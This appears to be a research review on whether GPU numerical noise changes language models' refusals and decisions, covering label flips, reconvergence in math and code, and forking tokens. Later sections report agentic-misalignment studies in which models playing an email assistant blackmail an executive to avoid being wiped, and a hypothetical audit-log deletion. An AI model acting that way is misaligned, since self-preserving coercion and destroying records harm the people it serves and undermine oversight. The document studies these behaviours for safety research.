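The first experiments used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Batching changed 0.51% of the safety labels but only 0.14% of the capability labels, which suggested that safety behaviour was unusually fragile. In a smaller repeat with prompts chosen to be more sensitive, the figures were 1.68% and 0.42%. Kadadekar also checked whether sending requests simultaneously was a good substitute for explicitly batching them, and the two methods agreed in 99.4% of cases.

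But the labels came from automatic scoring. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as cases where the model had refused both times but in different words. Kadadekar estimates that the true rate is about 0.16%, or roughly 1 in 600.

This is close to the uncorrected rate of 0.14% for capability labels, so much of the apparent difference may have come from the scoring. Software can check the letter of a multiple-choice answer more easily than it can recognize every way of refusing. The estimate relies on one reviewer's judgment.

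The second set of experiments covered 15 models. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, so there was no sign that noise affected safety more. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. Scoring was again automatic, and the real rates could be lower if it made as many errors as before.

Kadadekar found no link between how often a model's safety labels changed and the type of alignment training it had received, though 15 models are too few to rule one out. Label changes were much more strongly correlated with how often batching changed the model's text at all (0.91). Part of this correlation is inevitable, because a label can't normally change unless the text does. But it also fits the argument about margins, since a model with more near-ties should have more changes in both its text and its labels.

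In these 15 models, 159 labels changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed from refusal to compliance. The pattern was the opposite in the third set of experiments, which varied the other requests in a batch of eight. Of the 31 changes with a clear direction, 28 were toward the unsafe answer.

The 28 cases are weak evidence, partly because they combine three conditions, so the same borderline prompt may have been counted more than once. The paper is also inconsistent about how these answers were scored, describing a language model judge in one passage and pattern matching in another. Overall, the other requests in the batch had no detectable effect, but the test could not have detected a difference smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22.1% of cases that requests had run together.

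Rounding is not biased toward refusal or compliance. In a near-tie, the direction of a change depends partly on whether the first run refused or complied. If the first run refused most of the borderline prompts, most changes will be toward compliance, and vice versa. The difference in direction between the two sets of experiments may therefore come more from the models and prompts than from the noise.

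The last experiment is the clearest evidence that noise can change a refusal. Kadadekar used an H100 GPU to rerun 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the first experiments. With standard kernels, 22 labels changed between batch conditions, all of them safety labels. With batch-invariant kernels, no labels changed and every pair of texts was identical.

This shows that the changes on this set-up came from how the kernels handled batches. It doesn't show how common such changes are, because Kadadekar had selected the prompts for being sensitive. Even with standard kernels, 33 of the 55 labels stayed the same, which isn't surprising because a near-tie that flips on one system may not flip on another. Kadadekar therefore recommends testing refusals with the same batch settings and kernels that the deployed model will use.

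### Why did another study find far more changes?

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that 5% to 12% of harmful requests received different labels in repeated runs at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The study gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Seeds have no effect at temperature 0, so differences in the text probably come from how the requests shared batches.

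| Model | Prompts with more than one label in five runs | Responses that differ from the prompt's most common label | Pairs of runs with different labels (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 3.3% | 5.7% |

The figure of 5% to 12% comes from the first column of percentages, which counts a prompt even if only one of its five responses had a different label. Kadadekar compared two runs at a time, which gives lower numbers. If one response out of five has a different label, 4 of the 10 possible pairs differ, and if the split is three to two, 6 of the 10 differ. The last column uses these fractions to estimate how often responses from two of Larsen's runs would have different labels, assuming that hardly any prompts received all three labels.

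Counting the same way roughly halves Larsen's figures, to between 2.4% and 5.7%. These are still 15 to 36 times Kadadekar's corrected estimate of 0.16%. But the most fragile of Kadadekar's 15 models had an uncorrected rate of 2.39%, almost the same as the low end of Larsen's adjusted range.

Errors by the judge explain some of the remaining difference. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran with random sampling, so it could give different labels to the same text. Larsen checked this on prompts where all five responses were exactly identical. The judge labeled the identical responses differently for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama, but for 9 of 154 (5.8%) with Qwen2.5.

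At least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen2.5 were therefore errors by the judge. If the same error rate applied to all 876 prompts, the judge alone could have produced about 51 changes. This estimate is only an illustration, because responses that vary may be harder or easier to label than those that don't. Larsen couldn't run the check for the other two models.

The judge may also have labeled two refusals differently because their wording differed, a common error in Kadadekar's automatic scoring. Larsen compared the judge with a second language model, which gave the same label to 89% of responses. But no person reviewed the changes, so nobody knows how many were real.

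Labeling partial compliance separately adds label changes, because a response can move between refusing and helping a little. Across all temperatures, 24.9% of prompts had more than one label. Larsen found that this fell to 11.4% when counting partial compliance as refusal and to 17.8% when counting it as full compliance.

Larsen's prompts also included many borderline requests. In a separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B over all temperatures, the 112 requests that involved copyright were by far the least stable. On average, 57% of the responses to a copyright request had the most common label for that request, compared with 99% for the 15 requests about self-harm. Most of the prompts that Larsen classed as unstable were copyright requests, and Kadadekar's safety tasks had no copyright category.

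We would expect this pattern if clear cases have wide margins and borderline cases have narrow ones. Prompts containing words such as "bomb" or "kill" were also slightly more stable than others. But borderline responses may also be harder for a judge to label, so the pattern doesn't prove that the models themselves were less certain on borderline cases.

Another possible cause is the number format. Kadadekar ran the models in FP16. Larsen's list of settings doesn't give the format, but these models usually run in BF16, which has eight times the noise. If the number of flips is proportional to the noise, Kadadekar's estimate of 0.16% would become about 1.3% in BF16. The models also differed in size and family. Running Larsen's prompts through Kadadekar's procedure, with people checking the labels, would show how much each cause contributes.

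In Larsen's data, most changes in the text left the decision the same. Llama's five responses were not all identical for 233 prompts, but all five had the same label for about 81% of those prompts. Qwen2.5's text varied for 722 prompts, and the label stayed the same for about 90% of them.

Random sampling changed decisions more often than noise did. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts received more than one label, compared with 4.9% to 12.0% at temperature 0. Both ranges include errors by the judge.

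### How wide are the margins of refusals?

Neither Kadadekar nor Larsen reports margins at the point of refusal. Their results fit the idea that noise changes only borderline refusals, but they don't show that the changed refusals had small margins. It is unclear whether anyone has measured these margins while varying the noise.

Islam and colleagues, who studied chaotic rounding errors, do give a margin of 0.62 nats for Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench. This is about ten times the median shift between GPU types, but far below the 4.6-nat margin of a choice with 99% probability. We can't tell from this number alone what the rival token was. If it was another way to begin a refusal, the margin between refusing and complying could be much wider.

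Random sampling gives an indirect estimate of how confident refusals are. For each of seven models, Howard and colleagues took the prompts the model refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each at temperature 1. Depending on the model, between 3% and 17% of these prompts produced at least one coherent response that wasn't a refusal.

The model refused the other prompts every time, but ten refusals in a row are too few to show that it would refuse 99% of the time. A model that refuses 74% of the time would still refuse ten times in a row in about 5% of cases. The sampling settings also excluded unlikely tokens, which could have hidden rare cases of compliance.

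The same experiments include a small direct test. To decide whether to let the model sample, the method first generates the beginning of the greedy answer again, reusing stored calculations from the prompt. Howard and colleagues note that vLLM's greedy output can depend slightly on what it has stored. Over 30 runs, 23 of the 8,512 refusals (0.27%) began differently at least once and no longer matched a known refusal phrase.

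This figure is of the same order of magnitude as Kadadekar's 0.16%, but it measures something different. Some of the 23 new openings may still have led to refusals, and the count excludes changes from one familiar refusal phrase to another. All 23 cases came from two of the three Qwen models, so noise may affect some models' openings much more than others'.

This evidence is mainly about refusals, which are usually the safe choice. The four models Larsen tested refused 78.5% to 92.5% of the time, and for each model, the prompts it complied with more often tended to have less stable labels. Confident compliance with a harmful request was therefore probably much rarer in these tests than confident refusal.

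Noise flips a harmful token under the same condition as a harmless one, so it should be no more likely to overturn a confident decision to delete the audit log than to overturn a confident refusal. But these studies don't show how often models make harmful choices that confidently.

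## After one token flips, does the response still reach the same answer?

The argument from margins holds only while the copies have the same preceding text. After a token flips, each copy continues from its own version, and the two responses may never match word for word again. They can still reach the same answer, which is called reconvergence. Most of the evidence on reconvergence comes from mathematics and programming, where software can check the result.

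### Why the texts rarely become identical again

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how each chosen token joins the input for the next step, so a changed token affects everything the model writes after it. From then on, rounding is no longer the main reason the texts differ. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) notes that later differences can reflect the model's ordinary sensitivity to different inputs. A different word can change the logits much more than rounding does, so the model may choose a different token even where the top one had led by a wide margin.

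The first difference can be trivial. In one pair of answers from Yuan and colleagues, the first word to differ was "know" in one and "have" in the other. The first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

van den Bosch (2026), in *Text Speeding Itself Up*, measured how often such texts come back together. Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, continued 300 encyclopedia, medical and legal passages for 100 tokens each. The experiment compared ordinary greedy decoding with speculative decoding, using three ways of guessing tokens and three lengths of guess, which gave 2,700 speculative outputs. The weights and prompts stayed the same, so this is direct evidence about numerical noise.

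Of the 2,700 outputs, 161 (6%) differed from the greedy text. These had 47 distinct divergence points, because a prompt that diverged usually did so at the same position and with the same new token whichever method supplied the guesses. All 47 were near-ties, including 25 exact ties, and the largest margin was 0.023 nats. The median margin over all positions was 3.0 nats.

After diverging, about two thirds of the 161 outputs shared a run of eight tokens with the greedy text. The median first divergence was at token 38, which left about 60 tokens for a shared run to appear, so more outputs might have had one if the texts had been longer. But the eight tokens could just be a stock legal or medical phrase. Because the earlier text still differs, the model's probabilities after the shared run differ too, and the two versions can diverge again.

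These passages had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the diverging versions meant the same thing. We need tasks with a checkable result to test that.

### Three levels of agreement

Suppose a model is asked how many pencils there are in 3 boxes of 12 plus 4 loose ones. Two runs can agree or disagree in several ways.

| First run | Second run | Same tokens | Same final answer | Same correctness |
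|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36, and 4 more makes 40 | 3 × 12 = 36, and 4 more makes 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 × 12 = 36, and 4 more makes 40 | The boxes hold 36, so there are 40 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 × 12 = 34, and 4 more makes 38 | 3 + 12 + 4 = 19 | No | No | Yes, both wrong |
| 3 × 12 = 36, and 4 more makes 40 | 3 × 12 = 34, and 4 more makes 38 | No | No | No |

If two responses to a problem have identical tokens, they give the same answer, and if their answers match, they are either both right or both wrong. But responses with different tokens can still reach the same answer, and two different answers can both be wrong. Comparing total benchmark scores can hide even more differences, because two runs can each solve 27 problems out of 100 without solving the same 27.

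Agreement on correctness is also easy to misread when a model is weak, because two runs can agree mostly by both failing. If each run independently has a chance p of solving a problem, both succeed with probability p² and both fail with probability (1 − p)².

| Chance that each run is right | Both right | Both wrong | Same correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
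| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 90.5% |

A model that nearly always fails scores as well on this measure as one that nearly always succeeds. Only the successful model is certain to be giving the same answer, because wrong answers can differ from each other.

### The same model in two number formats

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) report results at all three levels in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. They ran each model in BF16 and again in FP16 on the same GPU, with greedy decoding and one request at a time. Repeated runs in the same format were bit-identical, so the differences came from the change of format.

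Changing the number format is a substitute for the noise between copies that use the same format, and the two disturbances can be similar in size. In TinyLlama, a small open model with 1.1 billion parameters, switching from BF16 to FP16 changed the final internal state by about 1.1% of its size. Raising the batch size from 1 to 8 within one format changed it by about 1.3%.

However, the two formats also round the stored weights differently, so the copies are not exactly the same model. When Du and colleagues kept the weights in the two formats but did all the calculations in FP32, 12% of TinyLlama's responses still differed. In some Qwen models, FP16 produced invalid numbers that made every response diverge. The results below come from other models.

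The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school math questions, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems graded by running each program against tests.

| Model and task | Same tokens | Same final answer | Same correctness | Accuracy in BF16 and FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B, GSM8K | 41% | 58% | Not reported | About 2% to 4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 18% to 25%, depending on the prompt format | Not reported | 81% | 27% and 28% |
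| Llama-3.2-3B with its chat template, GSM8K | Not reported | Not reported | 98% | 66% and 66% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, HumanEval | 32% | Not reported | 100% | 0.6% and 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HumanEval | 26.2% | Not reported | 97.6% | 50.0% and 52.4% |

Each GSM8K test used 100 problems. TinyLlama gave the same final answer on 58 of them, but in 41 of those cases the whole text was identical, so the answer had to match. Of the 59 responses that diverged, only 17 (29%) still reached the same answer. The model solved very few of these problems, so nearly all the answers it repeated were wrong.

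Du and colleagues prevented some of the flips by recalculating the last step of the model in FP32 whenever the margin was below 0.001 nats. This raised the share of identical texts from 41% to 63% and the share of identical answers from 58% to 72%, so the flips had been changing some of the answers, not only the wording.

Switching Qwen2.5-3B, a larger model, from BF16 to FP16 changed its GSM8K score by only one point, from 27% to 28%, even though 19 problems changed correctness. The model solved 9 of these only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. It solved another 18 in both formats, so success depended on the format for about half of the 37 problems it solved at least once.

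This is still more agreement than chance would produce. If success in one format were unrelated to success in the other, about 40 problems would have changed outcome instead of 19. Some problems were presumably so easy or so hard that the model's choice of words didn't affect whether it solved them.

Llama-3.2-3B was much steadier, with only 2 changes in 100 problems. Du and colleagues caution that two cases are too few to show how the effect depends on accuracy. The two models also had different kinds of prompt. The Llama test used the chat template, the prompt format the model was trained on. Without the template, Llama's accuracy in BF16 was 24% instead of 66%. Qwen2.5-3B had a plain prompt, which may have made its answers less certain than they would be in ordinary use.

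The HumanEval result for Qwen2.5-3B is the strongest sign of reconvergence. FP16 and BF16 produced different text for 121 of the 164 problems, but the pass/fail result changed for only 4 of them. All 4 passed in FP16 and failed in BF16, which could easily be chance with so few cases. TinyLlama's perfect agreement is weak evidence because it solved only 1 of the 164 problems.

Qwen2.5-3B passed about half of the problems, but it must have solved some reliably and failed others reliably. If it had had a 50% chance of passing each problem, about half of the verdicts would have changed when the text did, and fewer than that changed. A model can score 50% even if its result on each problem almost never changes, so average accuracy is a poor guide to how stable its answers are.

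The same model was much less stable in mathematics, perhaps partly because of which tokens flipped. Du and colleagues found that digits were over-represented by a factor of eight among the flipped tokens. Changing a digit in a sum usually changes the answer, whereas renaming a variable doesn't change what a program does. The measure also matters, because agreement on HumanEval depended only on whether each program passed, so two failing programs counted as agreeing even if they failed for different reasons.

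### Changing only the hardware and batch

Yuan and colleagues had four models answer the same problems with greedy decoding in each of twelve set-ups. The set-ups differ only in hardware and batch size, so comparing them within one number format gives direct evidence about numerical noise. The team describes its work as the first systematic investigation of how numerical precision affects reproducibility in text generation.

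Two of the models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before answering. The researchers let them write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other two. The tests included MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems, and AIME'24, which has 30 hard problems from an American competition.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave diverging responses to more than 90% of MATH500 problems in BF16, but to only 2.2% in FP32. A problem is counted if any of its 12 responses diverged from the others, so two set-ups picked at random would differ less often.

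The effect on accuracy was much smaller on most tests. The table shows the standard deviation, or how far a typical result was from the average, across the 12 set-ups in BF16.

| Model | AIME'24 accuracy, points | MATH500 accuracy, points | LiveCodeBench-Easy accuracy, points | MATH500 response length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 1.67 | 2,774 |
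| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 2.31 | 4,015 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 124 |

LiveCodeBench-Easy is a set of programming problems. In FP32, none of the standard deviations in accuracy exceeded 0.37 points.

The study's summary describes the first result as "up to 9% variation in accuracy". That figure is the standard deviation across the twelve set-ups, and the gap between the best and the worst was larger. Twelve scores can have a standard deviation of 9.15 points only if the highest and lowest are at least 17.5 points apart. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the best set-up must have solved at least six more problems than the worst.

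AIME'24 is also a very small test. If individual answers change equally often on both benchmarks, the standard deviation is about four times as large on 30 problems as on 500, because fewer of the changes cancel out. For three of the four models, the difference between the two mathematics columns is no larger than this. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied about twice as much on AIME'24 as the size of the test would explain. That suggests its answers were less stable on the harder problems, but the evidence is limited to one model and 30 problems.

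More answers may have changed on MATH500 than the small variation in scores suggests, because gains and losses can cancel in the total, as with Qwen2.5-3B. If the result on each problem varies independently, a standard deviation of 1.04 points means that about 11% of problems change correctness between two set-ups. This estimate is rough because Yuan and colleagues report total scores, not changes on individual problems. Far more than 11% of the texts probably differed, so most of the diverging responses would have stayed right or stayed wrong.

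Later studies, including those by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty and by Cooper and colleagues, found the same contrast between number formats. Du and colleagues found that TinyLlama produced the same text in FP16 as in FP32 on 90% of GSM8K problems, compared with 42% in BF16. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 82% and 23%. All of these results compare text, so they confirm that lower precision makes responses diverge, but they don't show that accuracy on hard problems varies as much as it did on AIME'24.

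### What helps two runs reach the same answer?

A model that would solve a problem from almost any reasonable opening should reach the same answer more often after an early word changes. The results fit this idea, but nobody has isolated the effect of capability. Llama-3.2-3B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K and its correctness changed less often, but the comparison changes both the model and the prompt format. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-3B was almost as stable as Llama had been on GSM8K, despite its lower accuracy. A better test would sample many solutions to each problem to estimate how reliably the model solves it, then check whether noise changes the answer mainly on the uncertain ones.

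Long reasoning makes the texts differ more. On MATH500, the standard deviation of response length was thousands of tokens for the reasoning models, but 53 and 124 tokens for the other two models. Part of this gap comes from the reasoning models' higher length limit. Their accuracy varied only slightly more, by 1.04 and 1.59 points compared with 0.83 and 0.94. A long chain of reasoning offers more chances to go wrong, but it may also let the model notice and correct a mistake. On LiveCodeBench-Easy, however, the reasoning models' accuracy varied about twice as much as that of the other models.

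Findings conflict on whether length alone makes divergence more likely. In the speculative decoding test by Khan and Kumar R, 32% of responses had diverged by token 64 and 60% by token 128, as we would expect if every extra token adds another chance of a flip. But Du and colleagues saw no increase in divergence when they moved from GSM8K to longer mathematics problems, where responses were roughly three times as long. TinyLlama's responses were identical in both formats on 41% of the GSM8K problems and 44% of the longer ones. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 31% and 30%.

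Du and colleagues suggest that the rate had already levelled off. This could happen if near-ties cluster, so that some responses diverge early and others contain hardly any positions where they could. But the longer test had only 50 problems and could have missed a moderate increase. It also compared only the texts, so it doesn't show whether longer responses reconverge less often.

The position of the first divergence could also matter, though this has only been inferred. A flip after the model has worked out the answer can hardly change it, while a flip near the start might lead to a different method. Yuan and colleagues suggest that divergence in FP32 does less harm because it tends to come later. But only about 11 of the 500 problems diverged in FP32, which is enough to explain the stable accuracy. An early flip also gives the model more time to recover, and it may only be a harmless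 change of wording, such as "have" instead of "know". Researchers could test whether position matters by grouping diverging pairs by where they first differ and comparing how often their final answers match.

Responses often diverge early, at least between formats. Du and colleagues found a median first divergence between tokens 34 and 50 for the models outside the Qwen family. Many responses therefore diverge before most of the reasoning is written, and those that still agree at the end reached the same result through different reasoning.

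Responses probably reach the same answer after a flip more easily in mathematics and code than in other tasks. The pencil problem has several correct routes, such as multiplying 3 by 12 or adding 12 three times, and they all lead to 40, while mistakes lead to many different numbers. This explanation is also an inference, since none of these experiments compared tasks with one right answer to similar tasks with many acceptable ones. If it is correct, the high agreement on HumanEval may not carry over to a decision such as whether to delete an audit log, where there can be more than one sound way to weigh the same facts and there is no test for the correct outcome.

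## Can a small change in the reasoning change a harmful decision?

The margin at the moment of acting measures how strongly a model favors an action, given everything it has written so far. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it acts, and it may be confident only because of what those tokens say. If noise changes one early token, two copies could reach opposite decisions, both confidently. This is the main objection to the argument that a confident choice stays the same in every copy.

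### Two confident copies that disagree

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to clear a folder that contains the audit log. The assistant begins its reasoning with "My main job here is to", and the two most likely next tokens are "protect" at 50.5% and "follow" at 49.5%. The margin is only 0.02 nats, so noise can easily change which one the model picks.

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Token at the near-tie | protect | follow |
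| Reasoning that follows | The log is evidence, and the auditors will need it | The manager wants an empty folder |
| Word in the final command | keep | delete |
| Margin at that word | 7 nats | 7 nats |
| Probability of that word | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Seven nats is more than 100 times the median shift between GPU types, so noise would almost never change either final word. The copies disagree only because of a near-tie much earlier in the text.

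The outcome probability is the chance that a run continued from a given point ends in a given decision. After "protect", the outcome probability of deleting the log is 0.1%, and after "follow" it is 99.9%. Before either word, it is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each word is, or about 49.5%. Repeated random runs from the original prompt would therefore delete the log about half the time, even though the model would seem almost certain to someone who looked only at the final word.

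### Two factors

The chance that noise changes the decision is the product of two factors:

chance that the decision differs = chance of a flip before the model commits × chance that the decision differs given that flip.

A model has committed to a decision once the outcome probability is close to 0% or 100% and no likely continuation would change that. A later flip can still change the wording, but it rarely changes the decision.

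The first factor depends mostly on how much the model writes before it decides. The table combines the earlier estimate for two GPU types in BF16, a chance of about 0.3% per token, with three possible values of the second factor.

| Tokens before the model commits | Chance of a flip | Decision differs after 5% of flips | After 50% | After 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
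| 300 | 61% | 3% | 31% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 5% | 48% | 96% |

If a model starts its refusal within a few tokens, numerical noise has little chance to change a token first, so the overall chance of a different decision is small. If the model reasons at length, noise will almost certainly change at least one token, and the overall chance depends almost entirely on how likely such a change is to alter the decision.

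Random sampling can help estimate the second factor. At a near-tie, a flip replaces one token with another that the model was almost as likely to write, so sampling would choose each about half the time. Continuations sampled from both tokens therefore show where a flip could lead.

The sampling results below are indirect evidence about numerical noise because resampling is an imperfect substitute for it. Some studies resample whole sentences, which changes many tokens at once, including tokens that noise could never select. They also generate the rest of the text by random sampling, while a copy of the model that uses greedy decoding follows a single path. Even if 70 of 100 sampled continuations delete the log, the greedy continuation may keep it.

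### How often can one token change the answer?

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues proposed that some single tokens, which they called forking tokens, largely determine how a text ends. They looked for these tokens in the answers that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, gave to 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

For each question, they started with one answer from the model, such as its greedy answer. At every position they tried up to ten of the most likely tokens, as long as each had a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each one. A second model extracted the final answers. They used these to estimate how likely each possible final answer was at each position, then used a statistical test to look for change points, where these probabilities jumped.

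In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. At the start, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely, but the model was only about 40% certain. At token 34 it wrote "Mia", and from then on it was almost 100% certain of a wrong answer, Mia Sara. This certainty came from the model's own earlier text, as in the two-branch example.

| Task | What the model had to do | Questions with at least one change point |
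|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is heads up | 0% |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two endings | 7% |
| GSM8K | Solve school math problems | 27% |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice math problems | 30% |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |

In six of the seven tasks, most questions had no change point. The change points that did occur were not always early in the reasoning. In LastLetter, many occurred only when the model wrote the answer itself.

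Noise can change which branch a model takes at a fork only if the two options are nearly tied. In a physics question from MMLU, the answer depended on whether the model wrote "9" (54% probability) or "8" (29%). This margin of 0.62 nats is about ten times the median shift between GPU types, so random sampling would often lead the model to write "8", but noise rarely would.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how often a run would finish without sampling any token that greatly changed the outcome. The averages were only 13% to 33%, depending on the task. But this measure includes tokens that numerical noise couldn't cause the model to select, such as one with a probability of 5% when the leading token has 90%, a gap of 2.9 nats. The average for CoinFlip was also only 20%, even though that task had no change points, so the measure seems to count more than real changes in the model's decision.

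Some of the change points are doubtful too. Many of the strongest were at tokens the model had given a high probability. But writing a token that was already 95% likely can move the outcome probability by at most 5 percentage points, because the outcome probability before a token is an average over all the tokens that could come next, weighted by their probabilities. The method gives likelier continuations extra weight, so a few of the 30 continuations can dominate an estimate. This may have created jumps that plain sampling wouldn't show.

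Later work separates uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the outcome. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a next token that could be either "company" or "company's". Sampling continuations from both tokens shows that the choice doesn't affect the outcome, although it would look like a fork if we measured only how uncertain the next token is.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) followed one long solution to a math problem by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, an open reasoning model. During the first quarter of the text, the chance of reaching the correct answer moved between 62% and 100% as the model made and corrected mistakes. It then stayed at 100%, although six of the ten positions where the next token was most uncertain were in this later part. If other solutions follow the same pattern, many near-ties between tokens occur too late to affect the answer.

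Three examples in *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) are closer to greedy copies because both branches used greedy decoding. The researchers weakened a part of Llama-3.2-3B's internal state that favours common words. In one problem, the original model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends", forgot to count the birthday host and got the answer wrong. The altered model wrote "invited" instead, counted the host and got it right. In all three examples, the original model had already ranked the successful alternative second or third. But weakening part of the internal state is a much more deliberate change than rounding, and the researchers chose the examples as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how often such differences occur.

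### Which sentences lead to blackmail?

All of these tasks have harmless outcomes. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled the reasoning behind a harmful decision in a blackmail scenario. The scenario came from an earlier 2025 study of agentic misalignment by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere. Agentic misalignment means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative while working as an agent.

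The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is hiding an affair. Alex can accept the wipe, argue against it on professional grounds or threaten to expose the affair.

Macar and colleagues tested four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B. For each model they collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail. They cut each trace off before each sentence in turn and sampled 100 continuations from each cut at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens more than temperature 1 does. A language model classified the resulting actions.

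Removing a sentence once often isn't enough to measure its effect, because the model may make the same point again later. The researchers therefore used two measures:

- Resilience is the number of times they had to resample before the content of a sentence stopped coming back.
- Importance is the difference between the outcomes with the sentence and the outcomes in continuations where nothing similar appears again. They measured it as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

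Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were two outcomes, each with a probability near 50%, importance scores this small would correspond to a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points. A flip that removed such a sentence would probably not change the decision.

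When the researchers removed statements that planned the blackmail, the model tended to restate them, but when it didn't, the effects were large. A flip that only rewords or delays the plan may therefore change nothing, because the model is likely to come back to it. But if the flip leads to reasoning in which the plan never appears, the copies will probably act differently.

The large effect of planning is partly built into the measure, which includes only continuations in which no similar plan appears. A model that never plans to blackmail anyone will seldom do so. Those continuations might also have avoided blackmail for some other reason, such as an early decision to accept the wipe. To judge the effect of noise, we would want to know how often replacing a single sentence changed the decision, whether or not the plan came back. When the researchers measured importance after a single replacement,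 it was similar for every kind of sentence.

In a second experiment, Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or an alternative plan. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect on the final decision. Sentences the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases they stopped the blackmail completely. So a sentence the model could plausibly have written can reverse a harmful decision. But the researchers selected these sentences for their meaning, and numerical noise would produce such a sentence only if the sentence began at a near-tie between possible next tokens.

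A decision can also build up over many sentences, with no single point that settles it. In another part of the study, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, then copied increasingly long portions of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually over many sentences. One flip would matter less in such a case, because later sentences could still lead to the same decision.

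Every starting trace in the blackmail experiment ended in blackmail, so the results don't show how often a flip would turn a harmless run into a harmful one. Starting only from these traces could also make the decisions look more fragile than they are. If a model blackmails in 30% of all runs and we restart one of its blackmail runs near the beginning, we should expect only about 30% of the continuations to end in blackmail, whatever sentence we remove.

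### How often do models choose the harmful act?

A model's rate of harmful actions over many random runs from the same prompt roughly limits how likely a flip can make harm. Suppose the model blackmails in 1% of runs, and its first token is a near-tie between two words with probabilities of 53% and 47%. Even if all the blackmail followed the second word, the model would blackmail in only about 2% of the runs that began with that word (1% ÷ 0.47).

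Only 1% of the random runs end in blackmail, so at most 2% could ever reach a later point in the text where blackmail was at least 50% likely. At least half of the runs that reached such a point would go on to blackmail. The same limit applies to harmless decisions when the blackmail rate is 99%. A greedy run could still be one of the rare exceptions, because greedy decoding follows a single path rather than averaging over many.

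If a model acts harmfully with probability r, two independent random runs make different decisions with probability 2r(1 − r), which is highest, at 50%, when r is 50%. Two copies separated by a flip at a near-tie can be up to about twice as likely to make different decisions, because they are certain to take different branches. In the audit-log example, two random runs make different decisions half the time, but two copies separated by the flip almost always do.

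In Anthropic's original tests, its models blackmailed in up to 96% of runs, the rate *Teaching Claude why* gives for Claude Opus 4. Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, ran a simplified version of the test 200 times on each of four models at temperature 1 and counted blackmail together with other coercive acts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports rates for two Qwen models in a version with up to 22 turns.

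| Model and test | Share of harmful runs | Chance that two random runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, original test | Up to 96% | 8% at a rate of 96% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 22-turn version | 50% (121 of 240) | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, simplified version | 41.5% | 49% |
| Grok-4, simplified version | 5.5% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4, simplified version | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B, 22-turn version | 0.25% (1 of 400) | 0.5% |
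| GPT-4o, simplified version | 0% | Close to 0% |

An early flip could change the decision most easily in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. But a rate near 50% doesn't prove that a near-tie between tokens separates the outcomes. The runs might diverge at tokens whose margins are too wide for noise to flip, so most greedy copies might still make the same choice. Hryszko also shuffled the emails in each trial, so some of the variation may come from their order.

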